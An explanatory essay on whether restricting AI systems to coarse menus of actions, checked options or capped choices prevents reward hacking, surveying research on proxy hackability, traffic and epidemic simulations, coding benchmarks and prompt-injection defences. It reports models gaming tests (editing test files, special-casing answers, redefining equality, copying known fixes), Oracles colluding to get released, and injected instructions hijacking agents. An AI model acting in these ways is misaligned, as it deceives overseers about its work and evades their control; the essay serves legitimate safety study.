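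Driving an omitted good to its minimum isn't always harmful overall. Starting from 2 of each good, the unrestricted AI would raise the total from 4 to 4.25. Neth's condition for harm is that some omitted good is now above its minimum, and every feasible state with that good at its minimum is worse than the present one. A company meets this condition if it already treats its customers fairly and no number of renewals could make up for the loss from abandoning fairness.

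### Finite lists of actions and finite lists of policies

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy could be safe however the AI optimizes it. They call a proxy and a true objective hackable on a set of policies if the two rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. A tie under either one doesn't count. If there is no such pair, raising the proxy score by switching policies within the set can never lower the true score.

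One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values at 1 point each. The proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either always or never clean each room, it has eight policies, and the proxy is unhackable on them because any increase in the score adds at least 1 point of value, while neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1. If the proxy counted only the attic, it would be hackable, because cleaning the attic alone would score higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

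The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can toss a coin to decide whether to clean. If it cleans only the attic, and only on half of all days, it averages half a point on both the proxy and true value. If it cleans only the kitchen, every day, it scores 0 on the proxy and provides 1 point of true value. The first policy scores higher on the proxy but provides less true value. The list of actions hasn't changed, but the robot can clean the attic with any probability from 0 to 1, which gives it infinitely many policies.

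Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is almost always hackable. If the AI can choose any policy, including those that select actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two rates all policies equally. The same is true of any set that contains some policy together with all slight changes to its probabilities. Restricting the AI to nearly optimal or nearly predictable policies doesn't help, because those sets also contain a policy and all its slight variations. The theorem requires only two or more actions, so it applies to a menu of four discounts as well as to one of 5,001.

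Skalse and colleagues show that when the set of policies is finite, any true objective has some proxy that is unhackable on that set, isn't constant and doesn't merely reproduce the true ranking. Their proof gradually changes the true objective into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, and the objective at the first tie is a suitable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original proof. If each policy is represented by a point that records how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions given less weight, the points must not all lie on one line. Two points always do, so the result fails for a set of only two policies, where a proxy can only agree with the true ranking, reverse it or rate the two equally.

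The theorem supports short menus less than it may seem to, because it shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and the company may not be using one. The four fixed discounts are a finite set, but renewals are still a hackable proxy, since a 30 per cent discount wins more renewals than a 10 per cent discount but earns less.

Hackability also doesn't mean that an AI will do harm, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Tossing coins can't raise the robot's best score, because an average is never higher than the largest number in it. The danger is that improvements on the way to the best score can reduce the true value, even near the top. Suppose the robot cleans the attic and the kitchen every day and the bedroom on nine days out of ten. It scores 1.9 on the proxy and provides 2.9 points of true value. If it gives up the kitchen and cleans the bedroom every day, its score rises by 0.1 to 2, but the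 true value falls by 0.9 to 2.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who optimize rewards must prevent reward hacking by restricting the possible policies or limiting the optimization. A short menu of actions doesn't by itself restrict the policies enough. A designer could rule out random choices by always carrying out the AI's most probable action, but a robot that knows the date could still clean the attic only on even days, which gives the same averages as deciding by coin toss. An AI that chooses one of four discounts for each of 100 subscribers it can tell apart has 4¹⁰⁰ fixed policies, or about 10⁶⁰. To make the set of policies small, the company would also have to limit what the AI can base its choices on, for example by making it offer everyone the same discount.

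## Experiments with finer and coarser actions

Pan and colleagues ran the most direct test of coarsening in a traffic simulation, where they rounded a car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step, ε. They wanted to know whether more capable AIs exploit flawed proxies more, not whether coarsening works as a safeguard. They counted finer control as one form of capability, along with a larger model, longer training and better information.

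In the simulation, an AI drives a few cars among many others that follow a standard model of human driving. The AI receives the position and speed of each of its cars and of the cars directly in front of and behind it, and sets each of its cars' acceleration. The true objective is to keep journeys short and acceleration low. The proxies differ slightly from this objective, for example by rewarding a high average speed instead of short journeys.

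Pan and colleagues kept the size of the model fixed and varied ε. As the steps became finer, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. This result strongly supports using coarser actions, but it is a single graph from one simulation, and it doesn't fit the usual explanation very well.

### A proxy that stayed flat

If fine control is dangerous because it lets an AI reach harmful choices that score higher on the proxy reward, AIs with finer control should have earned more proxy reward. When Pan and colleagues made the steps finer, however, the true reward fell and the proxy reward stayed the same. When they enlarged the model, the proxy reward did rise as the true reward fell. An exploit by definition raises the proxy reward, so a policy that does more harm for the same proxy reward is not strictly an exploit.

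One explanation is that many ways of driving earn nearly the same score but differ in how well they serve the true objective. Training produces one of them for reasons that have little to do with the score, and with finer control it happened to produce a worse one. If so, coarser actions helped in this simulation, but there would be no reason to expect them to help in another.

Alternatively, rounding may have improved the driving directly. The true objective penalizes acceleration, and rounding turns any requested acceleration smaller than half a step into zero. Suppose the AI keeps requesting accelerations of 0.2 metres per second squared. With a step of 0.1, the car carries out every request and each one lowers the true reward, whereas a step of 0.5 rounds them all to zero. A proxy that gives little weight to acceleration would barely change. The true reward would then be higher with coarse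 steps even though they had blocked no exploit, and a designer could get the same benefit by smoothing the car's movements.

Pan and colleagues also don't say whether the AI learned with the rounding in place. If it didn't, the result may make coarsening look better than it is.

The fixed model size also limits the result. On four of their nine proxies, Pan and colleagues found a model size at which behaviour changes abruptly and the true reward drops, which they call a phase transition. A coarse grid that looks safe with a small model may therefore fail with a larger one, and tests on the small model do little to predict the failure. A better experiment would combine several step sizes with several model sizes and record what the cars did in each case.

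Because of these sudden changes, Pan and colleagues proposed a different safeguard, which compares an AI's actions with those of a trusted policy and flags large differences. Each detector they tried did poorly on at least one task. In the epidemic simulation, one detector scored 88 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50, while another scored 45.

### Harm with only a few options

The same paper covers three other simulations, two of which already have coarse actions. The table gives the number of proxies for which the true reward fell as the model grew.

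| Simulation | What the AI chooses | Proxies tested | Proxies on which the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | An acceleration, at any value | 4 | 3 |
| Blood glucose | An insulin dose, of any size | 1 | 1 |
| Epidemic | One of 3 moves among 5 stages | 2 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | One of 18 moves | 2 | 0 |

Four of the five proxies led to harm in simulations with continuous actions, compared with one of the four in simulations with short lists of actions. This is weak evidence for coarsening, because a split at least this lopsided in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in six, and the simulations differ in much more than their actions. The table also counts both Riverraid proxies as harmless, although longer training eventually lowered the true reward on one of them.

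The epidemic simulation, in which the AI adjusts social distancing rules, is the clearest case of an AI causing harm with few available actions. Its proxy includes public health and the economy but leaves out the political cost of restrictions. Larger models learned to tighten the rules early, before hospitals filled up. This scored well on the proxy because it kept both intensive care use and the average level of restriction low. But the public would have faced strict rules while seeing few signs of illness, and Pan and colleagues' true objective includes the unrest this might cause. The harm came from the timing of the restrictions, which the AI could choose freely.

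In Riverraid, the player flies a plane along a river and shoots enemies. Pan and colleagues rewarded the AI for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true objective. Larger models mostly flew better and scored well on both measures. But some AIs found a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the game's clock keeps running, so the plane survives without moving. Exploits that rely on software bugs are often narrow, but an AI with 18 possible moves could use this one.

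The best-known exploit in the paper is from the traffic simulation and needs no precision. The AI controls cars that are joining a motorway, and its proxy is the average speed of all cars. Small models learned to merge, which slows the other traffic a little. Large models stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there. As an invented example, suppose 20 cars on the motorway travel at 30 metres per second and one car waits to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 28, the average is 28. If it stops for good, the average is 600 divided by 21, or about 28.6. Stopping therefore scores higher on the proxy, although the car never reaches its destination.

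Rounding can't remove this exploit, because every grid of multiples of ε includes zero, and a stationary car with zero acceleration stays where it is. To stop, the car needs only one permitted braking value, which any safe car must have.

In the glucose simulation, harm can persist under coarser actions in another way, because the extra cost builds up over many doses. The AI minimizes a patient's medical risk, while the true objective is to minimize the patient's expected cost. Larger models gave more insulin, which lowered the risk but cost more than it saved. Pan and colleagues price insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. Rounding each dose to the nearest unit would barely change the total extra cost.

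### Taking away access to the tests

None of these AIs could write a program. Some language models can, but researchers have mostly tested a different kind of limit on them. They let the model write what it likes, but stop it from changing the tests used to judge its work, or from reading them. Blocking changes removes actions and blocking reading removes information, so neither is coarsening in the strict sense. The experiments still show what happens to exploits when a designer takes away some of a model's options.

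For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version they changed a single expected answer, so that a test might require 5 where the instructions imply 4. In the other they kept the original test and added a second that contradicts it. They told the models to follow the instructions, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests. A model can therefore pass only by cheating, and nobody has to judge its intentions to identify this.

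The harder set has 349 tasks based on real bugs in large open-source projects. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of them when one expected answer was wrong, and on 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. On a set of 103 shorter puzzles with one wrong answer, it cheated on only 2.9 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all those in the study, so the comparison between conditions is now more useful than the rates.

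By default, the models could read and edit the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests on the harder set, successful cheating fell almost to zero. Most of the few remaining passes came from models that made their programs flexible enough to handle unexpected tests. But the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks, because tests are useful for legitimate programming too.

Making the tests read-only brought honest performance back. It worked well against models that cheated mainly by editing the tests, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In this condition, Zhong and colleagues restored the original tests before scoring, so any edits a model made had no effect.

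Three other exploits remained possible when the tests were read-only. A model could write a program that recognizes a particular test and returns the answer needed to pass it, write one that counts how often it has run and answers differently the second time, or redefine what "equal" means. In one task, the tests required an error code to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 created a type of object that equals every string. It did this in the program it had been asked to write, without changing the test file. When the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on contradictory tests, they edited the tests at least 79 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14 per cent of cases. Read-only tests therefore protect much better against some models than others.

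In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured the effect of several limits on tasks that can be solved honestly, such as searching logs or building a data pipeline. Across 13 models from 2024 and 2025, the baseline exploit rate was 6.5 per cent. Reducing the files a model could reach lowered it to 4.1 per cent. Protecting the evaluation files and checking submissions more strictly lowered it to 3.8 per cent. With both of these measures, plus randomized intermediate results and a check on every step, the rate was 0.8 per cent. The models completed 82.8 per cent of tasks with all four measures and 83.2 per cent with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

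One of Thaman's cases shows why this interfered so little with honest work. A model had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 took two steps, listing the folder and copying the answers from a file it found there. When Thaman made that file inaccessible, the same model did the work honestly, since no honest solution needed the file. Hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* did interfere with honest work because the tests were useful for it.

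Thaman's low figure of 0.8 per cent covers only exploits that fixed rules could recognize in the logs, and those rules might miss a new kind of exploit. Exploit rates also rose when Thaman made the honest work harder but left the opportunities to cheat unchanged. The rate for o3 went from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from zero to 1.8 per cent. A limit on actions may therefore look more effective when tested on easy tasks than it will be on hard ones.

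Results from other benchmarks show that a score can depend heavily on what the model can access. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software repairs, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the known fix instead of working it out in 63 per cent of its successful solutions. Its score dropped sharply once Jain's team sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access. NIST reports that when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 per cent.

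Blocking one exploit often exposes another. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the AI company Poolside reports that after it removed the version history from its copies of SWE-bench Pro tasks, it found several deeper layers of exploits, some of which no change to the benchmark could fix. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) compared frameworks for separating coding agents from the software that grades them and found that none fully prevents misuse of access rules. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every model tried to obtain the answer even in an environment that didn't contain one, mostly on hard tasks.

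All of these limits protect places where researchers already knew that cheating happens, such as test files and version histories. Coarsening is attractive mainly because it might remove exploits nobody has noticed, but experiments of this kind can't show whether it does.

### An extra option that reduced cheating

In *ImpossibleBench*, one of the most effective changes Zhong and colleagues made was to give models the additional option of ending a task by flagging it for a person. The standard instructions were to stop if they found a faulty test, but models were also shown each failure and had to continue for a fixed number of turns. With the new option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

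This change helped even though it added an option, so fewer options are not always safer. It probably helped because the models previously had no honest way to finish. The discount AI is in a similar position when none of its four discounts suits a subscriber. A fifth option, such as passing the case to staff, might make its menu safer, but only if using it doesn't lower the AI's score. In *ImpossibleBench*, using the new option ended the run at once, so part of the fall may reflect fewer further attempts to pass.

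The number of attempts had a small separate effect. Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised honest success from 80 to 83 per cent and cheating on contradictory tests from 33 to 38 per cent. This is some evidence for limiting how often an AI may act, though doing so also slightly reduced useful work.

Models usually cheated more when they had more tools, but the larger choice of actions can't be the only reason. On the harder tasks, the simpler setup already let a model run any command, including commands that edit files. Adding a text editor and other tools made these edits more convenient but made few new ones possible, and cheating still increased. Zhong and colleagues suspect training is the cause, because models mostly learn in setups with tools.

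The wording of the instructions could matter more than any of these limits. On the shorter puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated more than 85 per cent of the time under the two loosest instructions. Under the strictest, which told the model to stop and explain the fault, GPT-5 cheated 1 per cent of the time, but o3 still cheated 33 per cent of the time. An experiment on coarse actions with language models would therefore need identical instructions in every condition.

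### Coarsening the score instead of the action

A designer can also leave every action available and make the score coarser. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on reward models, which are programs that score answers, in *Discretizing Reward Models*. They argue that reward models are oversensitive because they give different scores to equally good answers. For example, a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019 has several correct answers, since there were both singles and doubles champions. One popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. It gave a slightly higher score, −18.8, to Jack Sock, who won no title there that year.

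Such differences affect training because the usual algorithms compare each answer's score with a baseline, often the average for several answers to the same question, and push the model towards answers that score above it. Even if all the answers are equally good, training still pushes the model towards those the reward model scores higher.

The paper's mathematical argument assumes that answers fall into a few levels of quality and that errors are smaller than half the gap between levels. Suppose bad answers score 0 on average, good ones score 10, and errors are always below 5. Bad answers then score between −5 and 5, and good ones between 5 and 15. The raw score never ranks a bad answer above a good one, but errors can make two good answers differ by almost 10 points, and a model can spend its training optimizing for that difference. A single cutoff at 5 removes the difference and still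 separates good answers from bad ones. If the errors are larger, the ranges overlap and no cutoff can separate them perfectly. The Wimbledon scores violate the assumption, because a wrong answer scored higher than a right one.

In practice, nobody knows where to place the cuts. Viswanathan and colleagues run the reward model four extra times on each answer, switching off a random 2 per cent of its internal connections each time, to see how much the score varies. They group answers whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen amount, and replace the scores in each group with the group's rank. On a benchmark with many equally good answers, this raised the share of equal pairs that one reward model treated as equal from 41 to 79 per cent, but lowered the share of unequal pairs that it ranked correctly from 97 to 83 per cent. With a plain cut at the median, the same model ranked only about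 67 per cent of unequal pairs correctly. As with a grid of discounts, the position of the cuts matters as well as their number.

To test whether grouping scores prevents exploits, the team trained reward models that mostly favoured correct answers but also slightly favoured hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They then trained language models on either the raw or the grouped scores. When a fifth of the reward model's training examples concerned hedging, the language model trained on raw scores improved at first and then got worse, and its answer to a riddle ended up full of "possibly". The model trained on grouped scores hedged a little but kept answering properly.

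The team also tried clipping, which limits extreme scores but keeps fine differences between the rest, much as a cap does for actions. Clipping worked well when a tenth of the examples concerned hedging, but failed badly when a fifth did.

Coarse scores and coarse actions protect against different flaws. An AI choosing from a short list of prepared answers could still pick the most hedged one, because hedging doesn't require precision. Grouping scores can hide the gain from hedging, since each extra "possibly" raises the score only a little. The billing error in the discount example raises the score too much for grouping to hide, but a coarse menu of actions excludes it.

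Viswanathan and colleagues also trained a language model with four existing reward models under two training settings and gave it three tests of ability, for a total of 24 comparisons. Grouped scores did better than raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons and worse by that margin in none, though this is a lenient standard with only three runs per comparison. In one case, the average on a mathematics test was 51.6 with raw scores and 33.4 with grouped scores, because one run collapsed and began answering the examples in the prompt instead of the question. This didn't count as a decline because the runs varied so much, and the same kind of collapse also occurred in training on raw scores. Some of the gains came from avoiding damage. With one reward model, the mathematics score was 20.8 with raw scores and 45.1 with grouped scores, but the language model had scored 47.2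 before this training.

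## Menus of options checked in advance

A menu can also be safe because people have checked every option on it, provided they recognize the harmful ones. But some harms don't show up in any single option.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth Oracle is a question-answering AI that must choose its answer from a permitted list. They assume that release would earn the Oracle the highest possible reward, so it would prefer an answer that gets it released. No such answer is on the list, so it gives the permitted answer that earns the most reward. In the most cautious version, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

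### When a checked answer is still unsafe

The Oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer. If it instead collected points over 20 yes-or-no questions, it might sacrifice points on some answers to spell out a 20-bit message, and nobody has approved the million or so possible messages. An Oracle that gains nothing from later answers has no reason to do this. A designer can define the reward this way, but training may still produce an AI that pursues a different goal.

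The reward can arrive some time after the answer. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, L is a list of companies and the Oracle must name the one whose shares will do best over the next week. Its reward is (n − r)/(n − 1), where n is the number of companies and r is the named company's rank at the end of the week. With three companies, the Oracle earns 1 for naming the best performer, 0.5 for the second and 0 for the last.

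People read the answer during that week, and their reaction may change the result. Suppose companies A, B and C would rise by 5, 4 and 1 per cent if the Oracle stayed silent, but investors push up whichever company it names. If they add half a percentage point, B reaches only 4.5, so the Oracle does best by naming A. If they add 2 points, B reaches 6 and overtakes A, so the Oracle earns full marks for naming either. If they add 5 points, even C comes first if named, so every answer is correct.

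Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if the Oracle's output doesn't change which answer is best. They include a blank answer, ∅, in the list and write the condition as

arg max E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = arg max E(R(o′)),

where o is the Oracle's output, R is the reward, and each side picks out the answer o′ in L with the highest expected reward. In the example, only the half-point reaction meets this condition. Inspecting the list wouldn't reveal the problem, because a company's name is harmless to read. An inspector would have to predict what investors will do with it.

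A simulation in the same paper shows how large the effect can be. A published forecast changes a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If the Oracle forecasts 6 for a company that would have earned 6, the company earns 7.8. An Oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would forecast 10.5, which comes true only because people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a counterfactual Oracle, which is rewarded only when nobody sees its answer and a machine checks it. It learned to forecast 6. This design removes the Oracle's reason to influence readers, but its forecasts are wrong once people act on them.

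Some useful questions have no obvious correct answer to check against. If the Oracle has to choose a research project to fund from a list, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both its choice and another project picked at random, then rewarding the Oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. That comparison can be entirely subjective. Restricting the Oracle to the list makes this fairly safe if the funder would be content to pay for any project on it.

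Answers that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as when two Oracles supply 5 bits each to select one of 1,024 possible answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this arrangement if people can check the first answer, reward that Oracle and shut it down before they start the second. Suppose a machine has 32 cabinets of 32 parts each, and one part is faulty. If a test can show which cabinet contains the fault, the first Oracle can name the cabinet and collect its reward before the second names the part. If the only test is to replace a single part, people can't judge either answer until they have both. The two Oracles could then each supply half of a message that gets them released, and both would get more reward than they could by answering correctly. People read 10 bits in both cases, so the protection comes from the timing of the rewards, not from the list.

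### Language models that only select an action

Companies already use checked menus against a more immediate threat, prompt injection. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in an email or web page, and a language model that reads them may obey. The programmer Simon Willison assumes that anyone who can get a model to read their text completely controls what it does next, including which tools it uses.

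*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents that resist prompt injections. The simplest is the *action-selector pattern*. A user makes a request in everyday language, and the model translates it into one or more actions that the developers wrote in advance. Ordinary software then carries out these actions, and the results never go back to the model. A shop's chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order, open the password settings or open the payment settings.

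Suppose a customer asks for that link, and a note in the order record contains a hidden instruction to send the customer's address to a stranger. The model has already made its choice and never reads the note, so it can't follow the instruction. Hidden text could still reach the model if the customer copied it from a website into the request. The model might then choose the wrong item, but it couldn't do anything outside the list.

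The harm done by choosing the wrong menu item depends on the item. Opening the password settings by mistake does none, but cancelling an order by mistake may do a good deal. The furniture shop's chatbot in one of the paper's case studies is meant to cancel orders and file returns, and a user might try to make it return somebody else's purchase. Someone who reads "return an order" on a menu can't tell whose order the model will return. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would have the software ask for the user's credentials or limit the session to that user's data.

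The same case study shows a drawback of the pattern. The system compares each request with a list of requests the developers expected and blocks any that are too different, so it will turn away a reasonable customer whose request nobody thought of.

The loss is greater for an assistant that manages files on a computer. Users want to make requests like "find all my tax documents and put them in one folder". A model with full access to the computer's commands could in principle do this, though it might also delete files by accident. An assistant limited to a fixed set of commands never looks inside the files, so instructions hidden in them can't affect it, but it also can't judge their contents, which was the reason for using a language model. Developers also have to put most of their work into designing the commands. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the action-selector pattern to only these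 two of their ten case studies.

### Actions with blanks

Developers can make a menu more flexible by leaving blanks in its actions for the model to fill in. For example, one prepared database query with a blank for the product name can replace a separate query for every product. But a person who approves the query in advance approves only its fixed part, and its effect may depend on what the model puts in the blank.

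Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give an example with two file commands, one that searches for files and one that moves them. Both look harmless, but an agent that reads a file containing hidden instructions could use the first to find sensitive documents and the second to move them to a public network drive. This agent follows a different pattern, in which the model sees the results of its actions, though the two commands are dangerous because the model fills in their blanks, such as what to search for and where to move the files.

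*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves how much the blanks matter in a formal model of such agents, with software checking every step of the proof. An agent counts as secure if attackers can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from a reference agent, which does the same task under the same restrictions but never obeys hidden instructions.

In one of Dongol's examples, Alice's agent reads an email and Alice approves a reply. Her approval covers the next message, whatever it contains. The email includes an instruction to send Alice's private data, and the model obeys it after she approves the reply but before the agent sends it. The attacker receives the data, and because that message uses up the approval, Alice's real reply never goes out.

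In a second example, Alice approves the exact reply and the software blocks anything else, so the attacker sees only the message she approved. A small leak remains if the attacker can also time the messages. If the private data is identical to the reply, the injected message goes through and arrives one step early, so the attacker can infer that the two are the same.

Approving each exact option in advance is practical only if each blank has few possible values, as when the discount AI can fill in only 0, 10 or 20 per cent.

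### Measurements of short, checked messages

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the lost usefulness but don't measure it. Other researchers have tested related designs. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, divide the work between a model that reads untrusted text but can't act and a second model that can act but doesn't see the text. The first model may send the second only numbers, true-or-false values and items from a list that the developers have vetted. The first model is much like a low-bandwidth Oracle that advises another AI instead of a person.

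They built three agents this way. When the shopping agent looks at a product, the reading model scores each customer review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and, separately, on how relevant it is. The acting model sees the median scores and the number of reviews. The calendar agent receives possible meeting times from a fixed set of slots. The bug-fixing agent receives file and line numbers and categories such as "infinite loop".

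| Agent | What the acting model receives | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | The reviews themselves | 21.8% | 31.7% |
| Shopping | Review scores | 22.4% | 0% |
| Calendar | The emails themselves | 90.0% | 63.0% |
| Calendar | Slots from a fixed set | 91.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | The bug report itself | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Bug fixing | Numbers and categories | 45.0% | 0% |

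The restriction did not measurably reduce performance in shopping or scheduling, where a few values give the acting model nearly everything it needs, but it reduced the bug-fixing agent's successes by about a third. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to the bug reports, in which people explain the fault in ordinary language. Finding a suitable set of values for that agent also took considerable testing.

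This guarantee holds only if integers are limited in size and lists in length, because a large enough integer can encode any text, and so can a long list of small ones. Jacob and colleagues therefore cap the length of lists. Armstrong and O'Rourke worry about combined answers for the same reason.

The bug-fixing agent also uses a menu written by a model instead of a person. The planning model, which has seen only the numbers and categories, writes three possible plans. A judge that has read the original report picks one, but can return only its number. An attacker who controls the judge can make it pick the worst plan but can't add a fourth. A menu like this can suit each new task, as long as whatever writes it is trustworthy.

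*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested Armstrong and O'Rourke's other remedy, which limits the length of a message instead of checking its content. The reading model can send the acting model a hint of up to 100 characters at each step. Without hints, the agent fixed none of 232 bugs, because the acting model couldn't see the bug reports. With hints, it fixed 62.5 per cent, about as many as an undefended agent (61.2 per cent). Standard attacks succeeded 97 per cent of the time against the undefended agent and never against the one with hints.

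These hints kept more of the agent's usefulness than Jacob and colleagues' numbers and categories did, but nobody can check them all in advance, because there are roughly 10¹⁹⁸ possible messages of 100 ordinary keyboard characters. Hu and colleagues rely instead on the observation that attacks on the strongest models tend to need long texts, and add a detector that screens each hint. An attack they designed specifically for this system succeeded on 11 of 232 tasks. In a smaller test, longer hints made the agent more useful but also easier to attack.

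In both studies, the designers could work out beforehand what kind of information the agent would need. For *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plans along the way, for example because a website requires a login first. They found that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a popular older benchmark, require this. One defence they tested, Tool Filter, selects the agent's tools before it starts. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the agent completed 53 per cent of the new tasks undefended and 8 per cent with Tool Filter. The filter usually removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the request but turned out to be essential. Another defence, CaMeL, writes a fixed program for each task at the start, and the agent completed none of the tasks with it.

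*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that existing benchmarks overstate the usefulness of defences that shut out information from an agent's surroundings. A menu that people write and check in advance is likely to have the same weakness whenever the work depends on what the agent finds.

These attack rates count how often an outsider makes an agent do something its owner didn't ask for. They don't measure whether an AI uses its approved options well. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't stop somebody from misleading the reading model with false information. A dishonest review can still earn a 10, which is a permitted score, and enough such reviews will move the median.

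### Checking the tiers and checking the rule

Suppose the discount company has checked its tiers and removed the 30 per cent discount, which loses money. The AI may now offer each subscriber 0, 10 or 20 per cent. Every remaining tier earns a profit on each renewal, and none triggers the billing error.

Of the 100 subscribers in the earlier table, 40 renew at full price, another 30 need a discount of 10 per cent, and another 10 need 20 per cent. The remaining 20 leave whatever the AI offers from this menu. If the AI can tell these groups apart, it has several ways to win all 80 possible renewals:

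| Rule for assigning tiers | Renewals (the proxy) | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for everyone | 80 | $400 |
| 10% for those who would renew at full price, otherwise the smallest discount that works | 80 | $1,100 |
| The smallest discount that works for each subscriber | 80 | $1,500 |

All three rules use only approved tiers and earn the same score, so neither inspecting the tiers nor comparing proxy scores gives a reason to choose one rule over another. The most profitable rule also charges the most loyal customers the highest price, which may be what the company meant by unfair treatment. Inspecting the 0 per cent tier could not have revealed this, because charging full price is ordinary and the unfairness lies in which customers get which tier.

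Checking options means asking whether each action is acceptable by itself, whereas checking a policy means asking whether the AI chooses acceptable actions in the situations it will meet. There are usually far too many possible policies to read. If the AI chooses among three tiers and knows only which of four regions a subscriber lives in, there are 81 possible fixed rules, and a manager could read them all in an afternoon. If it also knows which of three age groups the subscriber belongs to, there are 12 kinds of subscriber and 531,441 rules.

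The company only has to approve the rule its AI has learned, not every possible rule. With 12 kinds of subscriber, it can print that rule as a table of 12 discounts. When the AI uses each customer's full history, the company has to test samples of its decisions instead. If the AI treats 1 per cent of subscribers badly, a random sample of 100 decisions has a 37 per cent chance of including none of those subscribers, and a sample of 300 has a 5 per cent chance.

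Even a large sample helps only if the reviewers compare the decisions in it. A reviewer who sees one loyal customer paying full price has no reason to object. A better test is to take a real subscriber's record, change only the number of years they have subscribed, and see whether the discount changes. But the company must foresee unfairness based on loyalty to test for it, much as it would to repair the score.

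An approved policy also goes out of date sooner than an approved menu. The company can check its three tiers once and rely on them until its costs or its billing software change. If the AI keeps learning, it may assign the tiers differently next month, and the company will have to check the assignments again.

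## Tiers and caps for an AI that may want something else

A company without the time or expertise to inspect an AI's rule for assigning discounts can still decide which discounts to permit. Economists call this problem delegation. A *principal*, here the company, leaves a decision to a better-informed *agent*, here the AI, but fixes in advance the set of actions the agent may choose from. The two disagree about what is best, and the principal can't resolve this with bonuses or fines. A wide choice lets the agent use what it knows, but also lets it pursue its own aims. Bengt Holmström introduced the problem in the 1970s, and his *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984) is the usual starting point.

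Tiers, grids and caps are all sets of permitted actions, so the theory can compare them directly.

### The standard case

Suppose the best discount for a subscriber is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent, and only the AI can tell what it is. Let θ be this discount on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is 10 per cent. The company's loss is the squared difference between θ and the discount the subscriber gets, measured on the same scale. The AI, which is scored on renewals, always aims too high by b = 0.05, or half a percentage point.

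If the company doesn't delegate, it has to give everyone the same discount, and the best choice is 0.5. The expected loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or 0.0833. If the company permits every discount, the AI picks θ + 0.05 each time and the loss is always 0.05², or 0.0025. With a bias this small, delegating to the AI is far better than not delegating.

With a cap at 0.95, the AI still picks θ + 0.05 when θ is below 0.9, and the loss is still 0.0025. When θ is above 0.9, it picks 0.95, the middle of the range from 0.9 to 1. The discount is then too low as often as it is too high, and the average loss is 0.1²/12, or 0.00083. The overall expected loss is 0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.00083, or 0.0023.

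No other cap does better. Under the general condition in Ball and Gao's *Benefiting from Bias* (2023), the best cap is the action the principal would choose if it knew only that the cap was binding. A cap at k binds when θ is above k − b, and θ then averages (1 + k − b)/2. Setting this average equal to k gives k = 1 − b.

Suppose the company instead permits only an even grid of values (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1). If θ is 0.32, the AI aims at 0.37 and picks 0.4, the nearest permitted value. It also picks 0.4 for every other θ between 0.3 and 0.4, so its error is spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The expected loss is 0.1²/3, or 0.0033, which is worse than if the AI chose freely.

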